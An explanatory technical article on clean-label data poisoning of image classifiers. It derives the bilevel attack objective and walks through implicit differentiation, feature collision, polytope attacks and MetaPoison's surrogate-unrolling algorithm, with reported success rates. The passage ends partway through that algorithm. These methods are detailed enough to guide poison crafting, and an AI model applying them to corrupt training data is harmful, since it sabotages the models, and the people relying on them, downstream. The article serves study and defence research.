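# Clean-label data poisons built by gradient matching and bilevel optimization

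## Clean-label poisons and the optimization problem behind them

Data poisoning is an attack on a machine-learning model through its training data. The attacker alters some of the training examples so that a model someone else trains on them will behave as the attacker chose on certain inputs. A clean-label poison is a training example changed so slightly that its given label still looks correct to a person. For example, each pixel value in a photograph of a dog, labelled "dog", might change by at most a few units out of 255. To find changes this small that still work, an attacker can treat the pixels as unknowns in an optimization problem and solve for them. The problem has a standard form, and Goldblum, Tsipras and colleagues (2020), in *Dataset Security for Machine Learning*, regard the other methods of data poisoning as heuristics for solving it.

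The term "clean-label" comes from Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*. They worried that such an attacker needs no inside access and can leave an image on the web for a data-collecting bot to pick up. *SAGE* (2026), a paper on cleaning poisoned training data, cites earlier work finding that someone who bought expired web domains could have controlled 0.01% of an image collection such as LAION-400M, or about 40,000 of its 400 million images.

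### Training by gradient descent

A supervised image classifier is a function $F(x,\theta)$ that takes an image $x$ and returns a probability for each class. Its parameters $\theta$ are adjustable numbers, often millions of them, which are set by training on images with known labels. A loss function $\mathcal{L}$ measures how poorly each prediction matches the label. The usual choice is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to the labelled class, so the loss is near zero for a confident correct answer and large for a confident wrong one.

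Training then looks for parameters with a low average loss, and it does so by gradient descent. The parameter gradient $\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}$ has one entry per parameter, which gives the rate at which the loss would rise if that parameter rose a little. The training program subtracts a small multiple $\alpha$ of this gradient and repeats:

$$\theta_{k+1} = \theta_k - \alpha \, \nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}(\theta_k).$$

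In practice it computes each gradient on a small random batch of images, and one pass through all the batches makes an epoch.

A training image affects the model almost entirely through the gradient it adds to its batch. This matters for poisoning because whoever chooses the image's pixels can control that gradient, within limits. Turner, Tsipras and Mądry (2019) point out in *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks* that, under the usual losses, images on which a model does badly also have more influence on each update.

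Most of the experiments use two datasets. CIFAR-10 holds 50,000 training and 10,000 test images, each 32 pixels square, in ten classes such as plane, bird and frog. ImageNet, in the version researchers usually train on, has over a million training photographs in 1,000 classes. The networks come mostly from three families, all of which pass small learned filters over the image in successive layers:

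- ResNet adds shortcuts that carry a layer's input past it, and the number in a name like ResNet-18 counts layers.
- VGG is an older design, a plain stack of layers without shortcuts.
- MobileNet breaks the filtering into cheaper operations so that it can run on a phone.

### Attacker and victim

*Witches' Brew* (Geiping, Fowl et al., 2020) illustrates the threat with a security system that classifies images of luggage. An attacker wants the system to classify their own bag as safe, and can alter a small part of the training images. A human observer checks the whole training set, sees nothing odd and gives the altered images their correct labels. The trained system does well on validation data and goes into service, where it works normally except that it classifies the attacker's bag as safe.

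The picture of the bag has not been altered. In an evasion attack, by contrast, the attacker leaves training alone and perturbs the test input, but changing that input is often impossible. Shafahi and colleagues give the example of a retailer who wants a spam filter to catch a competitor's email. The retailer cannot edit that email, but can send messages to people whose mail ends up in the filter's training set.

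The victim controls everything else: the architecture, the random starting weights, the order of the batches, and any data augmentation (the random crops and flips that most training programs apply to images). How much of this the attacker knows varies from paper to paper. In the grey-box setting, the attacker knows the architecture but not the weights or the random seed. In the black-box setting, the attacker doesn't know the architecture either. In both settings, the attacker computes the poisons on their own surrogate model and hopes that the effect carries over to the victim model. In *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) give their attacker the clean training data, the architecture and the training scheme, and call this white-box. But they test from-scratch attacks on eight random initializations, so their setting is closer to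 grey-box than the name suggests.

The difficulty of the attack also depends on how the victim trains. The survey *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes training from scratch, where all weights start at random, from fine-tuning, where the victim downloads a pretrained network and fits a new classifier on top of its features. Fine-tuning is much easier to plan against when the feature extractor stays fixed and the attacker can download it too. In training from scratch, no part of the network is fixed in advance.

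The attacker may not choose labels. Without this rule the attack would be trivial, because the attacker could insert the target image into the training set with the wrong label, and a deep network, which can fit nearly any training data, would memorize it. In many pipelines, though, human reviewers or some outside process assign the labels. Shafahi and colleagues mention malware collections, which are labeled by third-party antivirus programs.

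Wrong labels are also fairly easy to find. Turner and colleagues trained a classifier on 1,024 trusted examples and used it to score 50,000 training images, 100 of which were mislabelled poisons. Among the 300 or so images with the highest loss, about 20 were poisons, and some were visibly mislabelled. This crude filter missed most of the poisons, but a defender who finds even a few knows that something is wrong. A more recent survey, *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025), still describes these "dirty-label" poisons as often the easiest family to detect.

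### Three goals

In a targeted attack, the attacker picks one unaltered test image (the target image) and a wrong class for the model to assign it (the adversarial class). Predictions on everything else should stay the same, which makes the attack hard to notice from the model's overall accuracy. *MetaPoison* (Huang, Geiping and colleagues, 2020) counts an attack as successful only when the victim model assigns the target the adversarial class rather than another wrong class. The attack success rate for a target is the share of victim models that assign it the adversarial class.

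Average success rates hide large differences between individual attacks. Xu and colleagues ran 900 attacks on CIFAR-10 with the gradient-matching method of *Witches' Brew*, pairing each of 100 test images of planes with each of the nine other classes as the adversarial class. The mean success rate was 78.94%, but about 59% of the attacks worked on all eight victim models, while about 17% worked on fewer than 40% of them. A paper that tests on ten random targets could therefore report a rate well above or below the mean by chance.

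A backdoor attack covers a whole class of images. The attacker chooses a trigger, such as a small colourful patch, and wants the victim model to assign the adversarial class to images from some source class whenever the trigger is present. The attacker therefore needs access to both the training data and the test-time inputs, but need not know in advance which images will carry the trigger. (Backdoor papers usually call the adversarial class the "target class", which is easily confused with the target image.) The success rate is the share of triggered source images that the model assigns to the adversarial class. Turner and colleagues compute it over all classes except the adversarial one, while others use a single source class, so the two figures are not directly comparable.

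Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2025) report in *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* that most backdoor attacks change both the image and its label. The obvious clean-label version, pasting the trigger onto correctly labelled images of the adversarial class, does not work well. When Turner and colleagues tried it on a quarter of that class's images, only one choice of class gave a success rate above 50%. The model can recognize a bird, for example, by its appearance, so it does not need to rely much on the trigger. A clean-label backdoor therefore needs changes to the rest of the image too.

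The third goal is to lower the model's overall accuracy. It is the oldest of the three, and Shafahi and colleagues consider it the easiest to detect, because the victim sees a worse model. Souri, Fowl and colleagues (2021) note in *Sleeper Agent* that such attacks on deep networks often perturb the entire training set, which few outsiders could do. This goal suits someone who owns the data and wants to make it useless to others.

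### Poison budget and perturbation bound

The attacker has two limits, a poison budget and a perturbation bound. The poison budget is the share of the training set they may alter. A common figure is 1%, which is 500 of the 50,000 images in CIFAR-10. On ImageNet, even 0.1% is more than a thousand images. The perturbation bound $\varepsilon$ is the largest change allowed to any pixel value on the scale from 0 to 255. Typical values are 8 and 16, or about 3% and 6% of the range, which some papers write as 8/255 and 16/255. A perturbation $\Delta$ must satisfy $\|\Delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon$, where the norm is the largest absolute value of any entry in $\Delta$.

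A poison budget given as a percentage is ambiguous unless it is clear whether the base is one class or the whole training set. *Narcissus* (2022), which describes a backdoor attack, gives its budget as both 0.5% of the adversarial class and 0.05% of the whole training set. On CIFAR-10, with 5,000 images per class, both come to 25 images. Attackers usually draw all their poisons from the adversarial class, so a budget of 1% of CIFAR-10 means altering 10% of that class.

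Two experiments that poison the same percentage of their data are not necessarily comparable, even when the base of that percentage is stated. In *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?*, Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues (2021) held the budget at 1% and varied the size of the training set. Success rates changed substantially, with no consistent trend across attacks. Their benchmark therefore fixes the number of poisons, using 500 for from-scratch training on CIFAR-10 with $\varepsilon = 8$.

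The bound only approximates "looks correctly labelled", and without a tight one, a poisoned image can stop matching its label. *Poison Frogs!* penalized distance from the original image but set no hard limit, and when Schwarzschild and colleagues recreated its poisons, one clean photograph of a cat became unrecognizable. Another attack, with a bound of 25.5, produced visibly noisy images of planes. Every attack they tested grew weaker once they imposed $\varepsilon = 8$, so a success rate means little without its $\varepsilon$.

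### The bilevel problem

With these limits in place the attacker's task has an exact statement. For one target image, in the notation of Geiping and colleagues, it reads

$$\min_{\Delta \in \mathcal{C}} \; \mathcal{L}\big(F(x^t, \theta(\Delta)),\, y^{\text{adv}}\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \theta(\Delta) \in \arg\min_{\theta} \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathcal{L}\big(F(x_i + \Delta_i, \theta),\, y_i\big).$$

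The symbols are:

- $x_i$ and $y_i$ are the $i$-th training image and its label, and $N$ is the number of training images.
- $\Delta_i$ is the perturbation the attacker adds to image $i$, and $\Delta$ is the collection of all of them.
- $\mathcal{C}$ is the set of permitted perturbations: $\|\Delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon$, and $\Delta_i = 0$ for every image after the first $P$, where $P$ is the number of poisons the budget allows.
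- $x^t$ is the target image and $y^{\text{adv}}$ the adversarial class.
- $\theta(\Delta)$ stands for the parameters that the victim ends up with after training on the perturbed data.

The right-hand part is ordinary training, which the attacker influences only through $\Delta$. The left-hand part is the attacker's objective, the adversarial loss, which is low when the trained model gives $x^t$ the class $y^{\text{adv}}$. The problem is called bilevel because the attacker's outer optimization depends on the solution of the inner one, training. To satisfy the clean-label rule, the inner problem uses the labels $y_i$ unchanged, and $\varepsilon$ keeps the images close to their originals. The target image appears only in the outer problem, so the victim never trains on it.

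Turning this into a backdoor objective takes one change. In place of the loss on a single target image, the attacker minimizes an average over images of the source class, each with the trigger added. Following Souri and colleagues,

$$\min_{\Delta \in \mathcal{C}} \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim \mathcal{D}_s}\Big[\mathcal{L}\big(F(x + p,\, \theta(\Delta)),\, y^{\text{adv}}\big)\Big],$$

where $p$ is the trigger, $\mathcal{D}_s$ is the distribution of source-class images and $\mathbb{E}$ denotes the average. The inner problem stays exactly as it was. If the source class is "dog" and the adversarial class "cat", the attacker wants dogs with the patch to come out as cats while plain dogs remain dogs. The attacker cannot average over all possible dogs, so they use a sample from the training set, and the backdoor then has to generalize to dogs they have never seen.

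To lower the model's accuracy, the attacker maximizes its loss on clean data. *A Convex-Analytic Reformulation for Poisoning Attacks on Logistic Regression* (2026) formulates the attack this way for logistic regression, a simple linear classifier. The outer level measures loss on only the clean training points, and the inner level trains the model on the clean and poisoned points together.

### Why the inner problem is hard

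The adversarial loss depends on the poisons only through the trained parameters $\theta(\Delta)$. Strictly speaking, changing one pixel of one poison changes the victim's whole training run, so the attacker would have to train a network on each candidate set of poisons to score it exactly.

Scoring is not enough either, because the search space is far too large for trial and error. Five hundred CIFAR-10 images contain about 1.5 million pixel values (32 × 32 pixels, three colours, 500 images), and the attacker needs to know in which direction to move each of them. That information is the hypergradient, the gradient of the attacker's objective, measured after training, with respect to the training data. By the chain rule it is

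$$\nabla_\Delta \mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}} = \left(\frac{\partial \theta(\Delta)}{\partial \Delta}\right)^{\!\top} \nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}},$$

with $\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}}$ for the adversarial loss. The second factor is easy, one ordinary parameter gradient on the target image. The first describes how every final parameter responds to every poison pixel. For logistic regression the inner problem is convex, with a single valley, and the attacker can replace training by the equations that hold at its bottom. A deep network has no such shortcut. Its final parameters are simply wherever a long run of gradient steps happened to stop, and the direct way to differentiate them is to go back through the run. Huang and colleagues put the length of such a run at roughly 100,000 steps in their CIFAR-10 setting, and called minimizing the full bilevel objective intractable.

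The formula also hides a difficulty that more computing power would not remove. It speaks of *the* trained parameters $\theta(\Delta)$, but the victim starts from random weights and sees the data in random order, and the attacker knows neither. Somebody who tunes their own learning rate by a similar bilevel method runs both levels and can fix the seed, as Huang and colleagues observe; a poisoner has no access to the inner one. What the attacker really wants is a low average over the victim's possible runs,

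$$\min_{\Delta \in \mathcal{C}} \; \mathbb{E}_{s}\Big[\mathcal{L}\big(F(x^t, \theta_s(\Delta)),\, y^{\text{adv}}\big)\Big],$$

where $s$ stands for the random initialization and data order and $\theta_s(\Delta)$ for the parameters that result from them. An exact solution for one run can be a poor solution to this problem. When Huang and colleagues crafted poisons on a single surrogate network, the poisons overfitted to that network's weights at that stage of training and failed on freshly initialized ones.

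So a practical attack needs an approximation to training that takes little compute and still holds across training runs the attacker will never see. Attackers have solved the inner problem exactly on small models and avoided it on deep ones by making poisons resemble the target in a fixed feature space. Other attacks unroll a few steps of training or match the poisons' gradient to the gradient of the adversarial loss.

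## Exact solutions on small models and feature collision on deep ones

If training brings a small model to the exact minimum of its loss, the attacker can use linear algebra to compute $\partial\theta(\Delta)/\partial\Delta$, the difficult factor of the hypergradient. The first optimized poisons used this method.

### Implicit differentiation

Let $R(\theta,\Delta)$ be the training loss in the inner problem. At the minimum its gradient is zero:

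$$\nabla_\theta R\big(\theta(\Delta),\Delta\big) = 0.$$

Suppose the attacker nudges one pixel and the victim trains again. The parameters move to a new minimum, and the gradient is zero there too. The left-hand side therefore stays at zero as $\Delta$ changes, so its total derivative with respect to $\Delta$ must also be zero:

$$\nabla^2_\theta R \;\frac{\partial \theta}{\partial \Delta} \;+\; \nabla_\Delta \nabla_\theta R \;=\; 0.$$

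This is a linear equation in the unknown factor. Solving it and putting the result into the chain rule gives

$$\nabla_\Delta \mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}} \;=\; -\,\big(\nabla_\Delta \nabla_\theta R\big)^{\!\top} \big(\nabla^2_\theta R\big)^{-1}\, \nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}}.$$

The method is called implicit differentiation, because the first equation defines $\theta(\Delta)$ without ever giving a formula for it. The factors are easiest to read from right to left:

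- $\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}}$ is the parameter gradient of the attacker's loss, the direction in which the attacker would like to push the model (with the sign reversed).
- $\nabla^2_\theta R$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss. It measures how stiffly the training data hold the parameters in place, and its inverse turns a push into a displacement. In a direction where the loss is nearly flat, a weak push moves the parameters a long way.
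- $\nabla_\Delta \nabla_\theta R$ is the mixed second derivative. It gives the change in a poison's training gradient, and so in its push on the parameters, for each small change to a pixel.

We can apply the formula to a model with one parameter, $\theta$, trained to minimize half the average squared distance between $\theta$ and $N$ data points. The solution is the mean of the points. The Hessian is 1 and the mixed derivative for any one point is $-1/N$, so the response is $1/N$. This is correct, since raising one point by a unit raises the mean by $1/N$. Adding a penalty $\lambda\theta^2/2$ to the loss increases the Hessian to $1+\lambda$ and reduces the response to $1/(N(1+\lambda))$, because the loss now rises faster as $\theta$ moves away from its minimum.

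The derivation works only if the Hessian is invertible and the gradient is exactly zero. Both conditions hold when the training loss is strictly convex and the victim trains to convergence.

### From support vector machines to influence functions

Biggio, Nelson and Laskov (2012), in *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines*, applied the idea to a classifier that separates two classes with the widest possible margin. Only the training points at or across the edge of the margin determine the boundary. While this group stays the same, moving one training point shifts the boundary smoothly, and the optimality conditions give the shift in closed form. The attacker copies a point from one class, gives it the other class's label, and moves it in small fixed steps that raise the loss on a validation set, solving for the classifier again after every step.

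They tested the attack on pairs of handwritten digits from MNIST, a dataset of greyscale images 28 pixels square, with 100 training images per experiment. In the runs they show, a single added point raised the error from between 2% and 5% to between 15% and 20%. That one point was about 1% of the training data. The attack is not clean-label, since it starts from a wrong label and sets no tight limit on the pixels. (Oddly, the optimization made the label look less wrong: a 7 labelled as a 1 lost the slant in its lower stroke.)

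Shike Mei and Xiaojin Zhu generalized the method in 2015. According to *Towards Poisoning of Deep Learning Algorithms with Back-gradient Optimization* (Muñoz-González, Paudice and colleagues, 2017), Mei and Zhu put attacks of this kind into one framework for convex learners with a quadratic penalty on the parameters, and replaced the inner problem with its optimality conditions. They took the idea from machine teaching, the study of how to choose training data that lead a learner to a given result.

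Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, reached the same formula from statistics. An influence function measures how fitted parameters move when one training point $z$ gets slightly more weight. Its classical form is $-H^{-1}\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}(z,\theta)$, where $H$ is the Hessian. Changing an image amounts to moving weight from the original to the altered version, so the parameters move in proportion to $-H^{-1}$ times the difference between their training gradients. For a small change, that difference is the mixed second derivative times the change in the pixels. Koh and Liang note that their attack is mathematically equivalent to the earlier ones, though they wanted the formula mainly to explain predictions and find bad training data.

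They kept the correct labels on their poisoned images and attacked Inception v3, a deep image classifier already trained on ImageNet. They froze every layer except the last and trained that layer to tell dogs from fish on 900 images of each. Training one layer on fixed features is logistic regression, so the inner problem was convex again. For each of the 591 test images that the clean model classified correctly, they looked for a change to one training image that would flip the prediction, retraining after each of 100 steps. Changing one training image flipped 57% of the predictions, changing two flipped 77%, and changing ten flipped all but one.

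The changes had to be so small that each altered image still rounded to the same 8-bit pixel values as its original. Taken literally, this means that saving the image in an 8-bit file would erase the poison, so the experiment is better evidence of the classifier's sensitivity than of what an attacker could post on the web. Koh and Liang also expected the attack to get harder with more than the 1,800 training images they used.

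They also tested the formula on a network whose layers all train, a convolutional network with only 2,616 parameters that had not converged after 500,000 steps. Its Hessian was not positive definite, so they added a damping term before inverting it. The predicted effects of removing a training image still correlated at 0.86 with the measured effects. But they measured these by continuing from the trained parameters for 30,000 steps, whereas a poisoner's victim may start again from random weights.

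### What goes wrong on a neural network

The Hessian becomes impractical to store and invert as models grow. With $p$ parameters it has $p^2$ entries, and inverting it takes on the order of $p^3$ operations. For a small digit classifier with 450,000 parameters, the Hessian has about 200 billion entries and would take up about 800 gigabytes at four bytes each.

There is a way around this, which both 2017 papers describe. The attacker never needs the inverse itself, only the vector $v$ that solves $\nabla^2_\theta R\, v = \nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}}$. An iterative solver such as conjugate gradients can find $v$ from products of the Hessian with a vector, and each product needs only two ordinary gradients:

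$$\nabla^2_\theta R \; z \;\approx\; \frac{\nabla_\theta R(\theta + hz) - \nabla_\theta R(\theta)}{h} \qquad \text{for small } h.$$

The requirement that training reach its minimum is harder to avoid. Training of a deep network usually stops while the gradient is still some way from zero, which makes the derivation's starting equation false. Muñoz-González and colleagues judged that training a deep network precisely enough to use the formula could itself take too much computation.

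Their alternative, back-gradient optimization, drops the minimum altogether. It treats the trained model as the result of $T$ steps of gradient descent and applies the chain rule to those steps, last one first. The attacker starts with $u = \nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}}$ at the final parameters and an empty total $d = 0$ for the poison's pixels. At each step back, with learning rate $\alpha$, the attacker updates

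$$d \leftarrow d - \alpha\,(\nabla_\Delta\nabla_\theta R)^{\top} u, \qquad u \leftarrow u - \alpha\,(\nabla^2_\theta R)\, u.$$

At the end, $d$ is the hypergradient of the shortened run. The calculation uses the same second derivatives as before, but repeated multiplication by $I - \alpha\nabla^2_\theta R$ replaces the inverse. Ordinary backpropagation would have to store the parameters from every step. Back-gradient optimization saves memory by running gradient descent in reverse, adding each step back to recover the earlier parameters as they are needed.

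The method worked on small models. With 100 training emails and 15% of the data under the attacker's control, error rose to as much as 30% for two linear spam filters and 25% for a network with one hidden layer of ten neurons. The method computed its gradients from runs of 80 to 200 steps. As in the support vector machine attack, each poison began as a copy of a training point with its label flipped, and the goal was to raise overall error.

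Muñoz-González and colleagues then attacked the 450,000-parameter digit classifier, training it on 1,000 images of the digits 1, 5 and 6 with ten poisons added. Over five random splits of the data, its error rose slightly but not significantly. In the same set-up, the error of logistic regression rose from 2% to 4.3%, compared with 2.1% when they flipped labels at random. They concluded that deep networks "seem to be more resilient" to a very small share of poisons, but said this still needed systematic testing.

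However, the attack's failure is only weak evidence that deep networks resist poisoning. The poisons optimized against the deep network hardly differed from the digits they started from. Muñoz-González and colleagues suggested that the shape of the network's decision function might explain this, but a search that had got stuck would produce the same result. Ten poisons may also be too few to raise the error across all images but enough to change the prediction for one. The experiment did show that a gradient through a short training run could be computed for a real network, though it was not yet useful. MetaPoison later built clean-label poisons by unrolling just a few training steps, and metagradient descent differentiates through the whole run.

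### Where hypergradients stayed in use

Small models are still worth attacking because regression, which predicts a number instead of a class, is common in industry and often linear. In *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings*, Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues (2026) attack regression using almost the same bilevel problem as in 2012. They note that the leading earlier attacks on regression used implicit differentiation and so had to train the model to its minimum for every hypergradient. Their attack instead estimates the hypergradient by reverse differentiation through a truncated training run, so the approximation has partly replaced the exact formula even on linear models. The attack changes both the features and the numerical labels of the poisons, so they are not clean-label poisons.

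The new element is a second objective. The attacker maximizes

$$\alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{val}} - (1-\alpha)\,\mathcal{R},$$

where $\mathcal{L}_{\text{val}}$ is the victim's error on clean validation data, $\mathcal{R}$ is the risk of detection, and $\alpha$ (here a weight, not a learning rate) sets the balance. To compute $\mathcal{R}$, the attacker shifts the regression line of a clean model up and down by one standard deviation of its errors, and multiplies the poisons' losses against the two shifted lines. A poison close to either line has a low $\mathcal{R}$. It looks like an ordinary noisy measurement, but many such points on the same side will pull the fitted line towards them.

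On four datasets covering loans, heart disease, house prices and household energy use, the stealthy poisons did less damage to an undefended model than unconstrained ones but got past the standard defences. These were TRIM, which keeps the subset of data with the lowest loss; Huber regression, which gives large errors less weight; and SEVER, which removes points with unusual gradients. At the stealthiest setting, $\alpha = 0.1$, most of them left the linear model with a larger error than no defence, because they removed genuine data and kept the poisons. The attack also worked on feed-forward neural networks. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues propose a replacement defence, BayesClean, which rejects points according to the uncertainty of a Bayesian regression. It did better than most of the alternatives once poisons passed 20% to 30% of the data. That share is far above the 1% budgets usual for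 images, but they justify it with the example of networks of identical sensors, where someone who can compromise one device can often compromise many.

### Feature collision

The attack that became dominant on deep image classifiers in 2018 needed no hypergradient. Koh and Liang had already noticed that their poisons barely changed an image's pixels but greatly changed its features, the numbers that the last layer receives as input. The change in pixel space was under 1% of the average distance between a training image and the centre of its class, while the change in feature space was about as large as that distance. An attacker who can move an image that far in feature space can choose where to put it.

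Shafahi and colleagues put it on top of the target. They start from a base image $b$ of the adversarial class and solve

$$\min_x \; \|f(x) - f(x^t)\|^2 + \beta\,\|x - b\|^2,$$

where $f$ maps an image to its features, $x^t$ is the target image and $\beta$ sets how closely the poison must resemble its base. Each iteration takes one gradient step that moves the features towards the target's, then pulls the pixels part of the way back to $b$. In the finished poison, a person sees a dog, say, and gives it the label "dog", but its features are those of the target fish. The victim's last layer is a linear classifier, and to get the poison right it has to turn its boundary until that spot in feature space counts as dog. The target is in the same spot, so it becomes a dog too.

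This objective doesn't involve training, and the attacker needs only the feature extractor, not the victim's other training data. On Koh and Liang's dog-and-fish task, one poison per target succeeded for all 1,099 test images. The median confidence in the wrong class was 99.6%, and test accuracy fell by 0.2 percentage points on average. The decision boundary rotated by about 23 degrees. The attack still succeeded on every target when Shafahi and colleagues replaced the penalty with a hard bound of $\varepsilon = 2$. But they note that the task was unusually easy, because the last layer had 2,048 weights and only 1,801 images to fit, so it could fit every label, including the poison's.

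### Surrounding the target instead of hitting it

A poison that collides with the target in one feature extractor may not collide with it in another. An attacker who does not have the victim's extractor can try to produce collisions in several surrogate models at once, but matching every feature in every model puts thousands of constraints on each poison. *Transferable Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Nets* (Zhu, Huang et al., 2019) found that parts of the target then became visible in the poison images. For example, a fish tail appeared in pictures of hooks that were meant to make the model misclassify a fish.

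Zhu and colleagues replaced the collision with a weaker condition. Take $k$ poisons with features $\phi(x_1),\dots,\phi(x_k)$ and suppose the target's features are a weighted average of them, $\phi(x^t) = \sum_j c_j\phi(x_j)$, with weights that are non-negative and sum to 1. In feature space, the target then lies inside the polytope whose corners are the poisons. A linear classifier's score for the target is the same weighted average of its scores for the poisons, so if it puts all the poisons in the adversarial class, it must put the target there too, however far away the individual poisons are. They also prove the converse, that if the target lies outside the polytope, some linear classifier puts all the poisons in the adversarial class but not the target.

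Their Convex Polytope attack looks for such poisons across $m$ surrogate models with feature extractors $\phi^{(i)}$:

$$\min_{\{c^{(i)}\},\,\{x_j\}} \; \frac{1}{2}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \frac{\big\|\phi^{(i)}(x^t) - \sum_{j} c^{(i)}_j \phi^{(i)}(x_j)\big\|^2}{\|\phi^{(i)}(x^t)\|^2},$$

with each $x_j$ within $\varepsilon$ of its clean original. The denominator stops a surrogate with large feature values from dominating the sum. Each surrogate has its own weights $c^{(i)}$, so the target can sit in a different part of the polytope in each model. Zhu and colleagues report success rates above 50% against unknown networks with 1% of the training set poisoned.

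This freedom in the weights turned out to be a weakness. The loss reaches zero as soon as the target crosses into the polytope, so the optimizer leaves it just inside the edge, where a slightly different feature extractor can put it outside again. Aghakhani, Meng and colleagues (2020), in *Bullseye Polytope*, fix every weight at $1/k$, which makes the target the average of the poisons:

$$\min_{\{x_j\}} \; \frac{1}{2m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \frac{\big\|\phi^{(i)}(x^t) - \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j} \phi^{(i)}(x_j)\big\|^2}{\|\phi^{(i)}(x^t)\|^2}.$$

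The change also made the attack roughly ten times as fast. Zhu and colleagues had described the search for weights as needing far less computation than backpropagation through the networks, but when Aghakhani and colleagues timed it with 18 surrogates and five poisons, it took about 15 of the 17 GPU-hours. Their attack, which skips the search, also succeeded more often, by 7.44% on average where the victim kept the feature extractor fixed and by 26.75% where the victim fine-tuned it. To target an object from different angles, they crafted the poisons using several photographs of it. Without any extra poisons, the attack then succeeded on 49.56% of other photographs of that object.

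### Features that move during training

All three objectives place the poisons in a feature space that exists before the victim trains. Shafahi and colleagues tested what happens when training can change that space. They took a small network already trained on CIFAR-10 and trained all its layers for ten more epochs with one poison, a frog image whose features initially overlapped with those of a plane image. After this retraining, the poison was back among the frogs in feature space, the plane was still among the planes, and the last layer's decision boundary had hardly moved.

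Training had corrected the flaw in the network's earlier layers. An image of a frog can have the features of a plane only because those layers extract features imperfectly, and a correctly labelled training image that exposes the flaw lets training correct it. The victim's training therefore works against the attacker's optimization. When the feature extractor was frozen, training could not correct the flaw and had to move the decision boundary instead.

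Shafahi and colleagues got around the repair by making 50 poisons from different base images and blending the target into each at 30% opacity, so that no easy change to the early layers would separate them all from the target. About 60% of attacks succeeded when the target was a bird and the poisons were dogs. For planes and frogs, the rate was 53% on random targets and 70% on the planes that the model classified with the least confidence. Blending at 30% can change a pixel by up to 76 units, far more than the limits of 8 or 16 used in later work. The setup also favored the attacker, because the victim started from the pretrained weights the attacker had used and its low learning rate kept it near them.

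An attacker can rely on the features even less when the victim trains from scratch, because the correctly labeled poisons help shape the feature extractor from the first step. Surrounding the target tolerates some error in the features, but the objective still doesn't account for how training on the poisons will change those features. In the from-scratch benchmark of Schwarzschild and colleagues, as Aghakhani and colleagues report it, Bullseye Polytope and the other feature-based attacks succeeded less than 3% of the time on CIFAR-10. On TinyImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, Bullseye Polytope succeeded 44% of the time, more often than Witches' Brew, which Geiping and colleagues had designed for from-scratch training. Collisions can evidently survive training from scratch on some data, but an attacker using these objectives can't tell in advance which data.

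## MetaPoison, which unrolls a few steps of training

An attacker can account for changes in the features by running some of the training before evaluating the poisons. MetaPoison, which Huang and colleagues published in 2020, trains a partly trained surrogate model for two more steps with poisons in the batches, then measures the adversarial loss on the target image. It then backpropagates through both steps to work out how each poison pixel should change. Huang and colleagues present it as the first clean-label attack to succeed against networks that the victim trains from scratch.

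### The two-step unroll

Let $\theta_0$ be the surrogate's current parameters and $R(\theta,\Delta)$ the training loss on a batch that contains poisons. The surrogate takes two ordinary training steps with learning rate $\alpha$:

$$\theta_1 = \theta_0 - \alpha\,\nabla_\theta R(\theta_0,\Delta), \qquad \theta_2 = \theta_1 - \alpha\,\nabla_\theta R(\theta_1,\Delta).$$

The attacker then changes the poisons to lower the adversarial loss at $\theta_2$, with a step size $\beta$ called the crafting rate:

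$$\Delta \leftarrow \Delta - \beta\,\nabla_\Delta \mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}}(\theta_2).$$

The pixels influence $\theta_2$ in two ways: directly, through the gradient in the second step, and indirectly, through $\theta_1$. With $u = \nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}}(\theta_2)$, the chain rule gives one term for each:

$$\nabla_\Delta \mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}}(\theta_2) = -\alpha\,\big(\nabla_\Delta\nabla_\theta R(\theta_1)\big)^{\!\top} u \;-\; \alpha\,\big(\nabla_\Delta\nabla_\theta R(\theta_0)\big)^{\!\top}\big(I - \alpha\nabla^2_\theta R(\theta_1)\big)\,u.$$

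The mixed derivatives have the same role as in implicit differentiation. The factor $I - \alpha\nabla^2_\theta R(\theta_1)$ describes how the second training step changes a displacement left by the first. Where the training loss curves steeply upward, the second step cancels part of the displacement. The optimizer therefore favours pixel changes whose effect survives another step of training. A one-step look-ahead and the feature-based objectives lack this factor.

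The formula amounts to two rounds of the backward recursion that Muñoz-González and colleagues used in back-gradient optimization. They had also shortened the inner run, as a NeurIPS 2020 reviewer of Huang and colleagues' paper pointed out. With only two steps, though, the attacker can store all the intermediate parameters and use standard automatic differentiation. A full run of 100,000 steps would not fit in any machine's memory, and its gradients would probably vanish or explode during backpropagation.

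### Twenty-four surrogates at different stages

Every derivative in the formula depends on the surrogate's weights. A pixel change that pushes a nearly trained network towards the adversarial class may not help with a network in its third epoch, whose filters are still forming. If the attacker trains one surrogate and updates the poisons alongside it, the last updates fit the poisons to the weights of the last epochs and undo their gains against earlier weights. This is a problem because the victim starts from new random weights and passes through every stage of training.

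Huang and colleagues therefore spread the surrogates over the whole course of training. The algorithm runs as follows:

1. Train 24 surrogates from different random starts and stop each at a different epoch, so that the ensemble covers early, middle and late training.
2. Copy each surrogate's weights, take $K = 2$ training steps on the copy with poisons in the data, and record the adversarial loss on the target image.
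3. Average the 24 losses, compute the gradient with respect to the poison pixels, update the pixels with Adam (a form of gradient descent that adapts the step size for each variable), and bring any pixel that has left the permitted range back inside it.
4. Discard the copies and train each surrogate for one ordinary epoch.
5. Give new random weights to any surrogate that has passed the last epoch in the range, and start it again from epoch 0.
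6. Return to step 2, for 60 updates in all.

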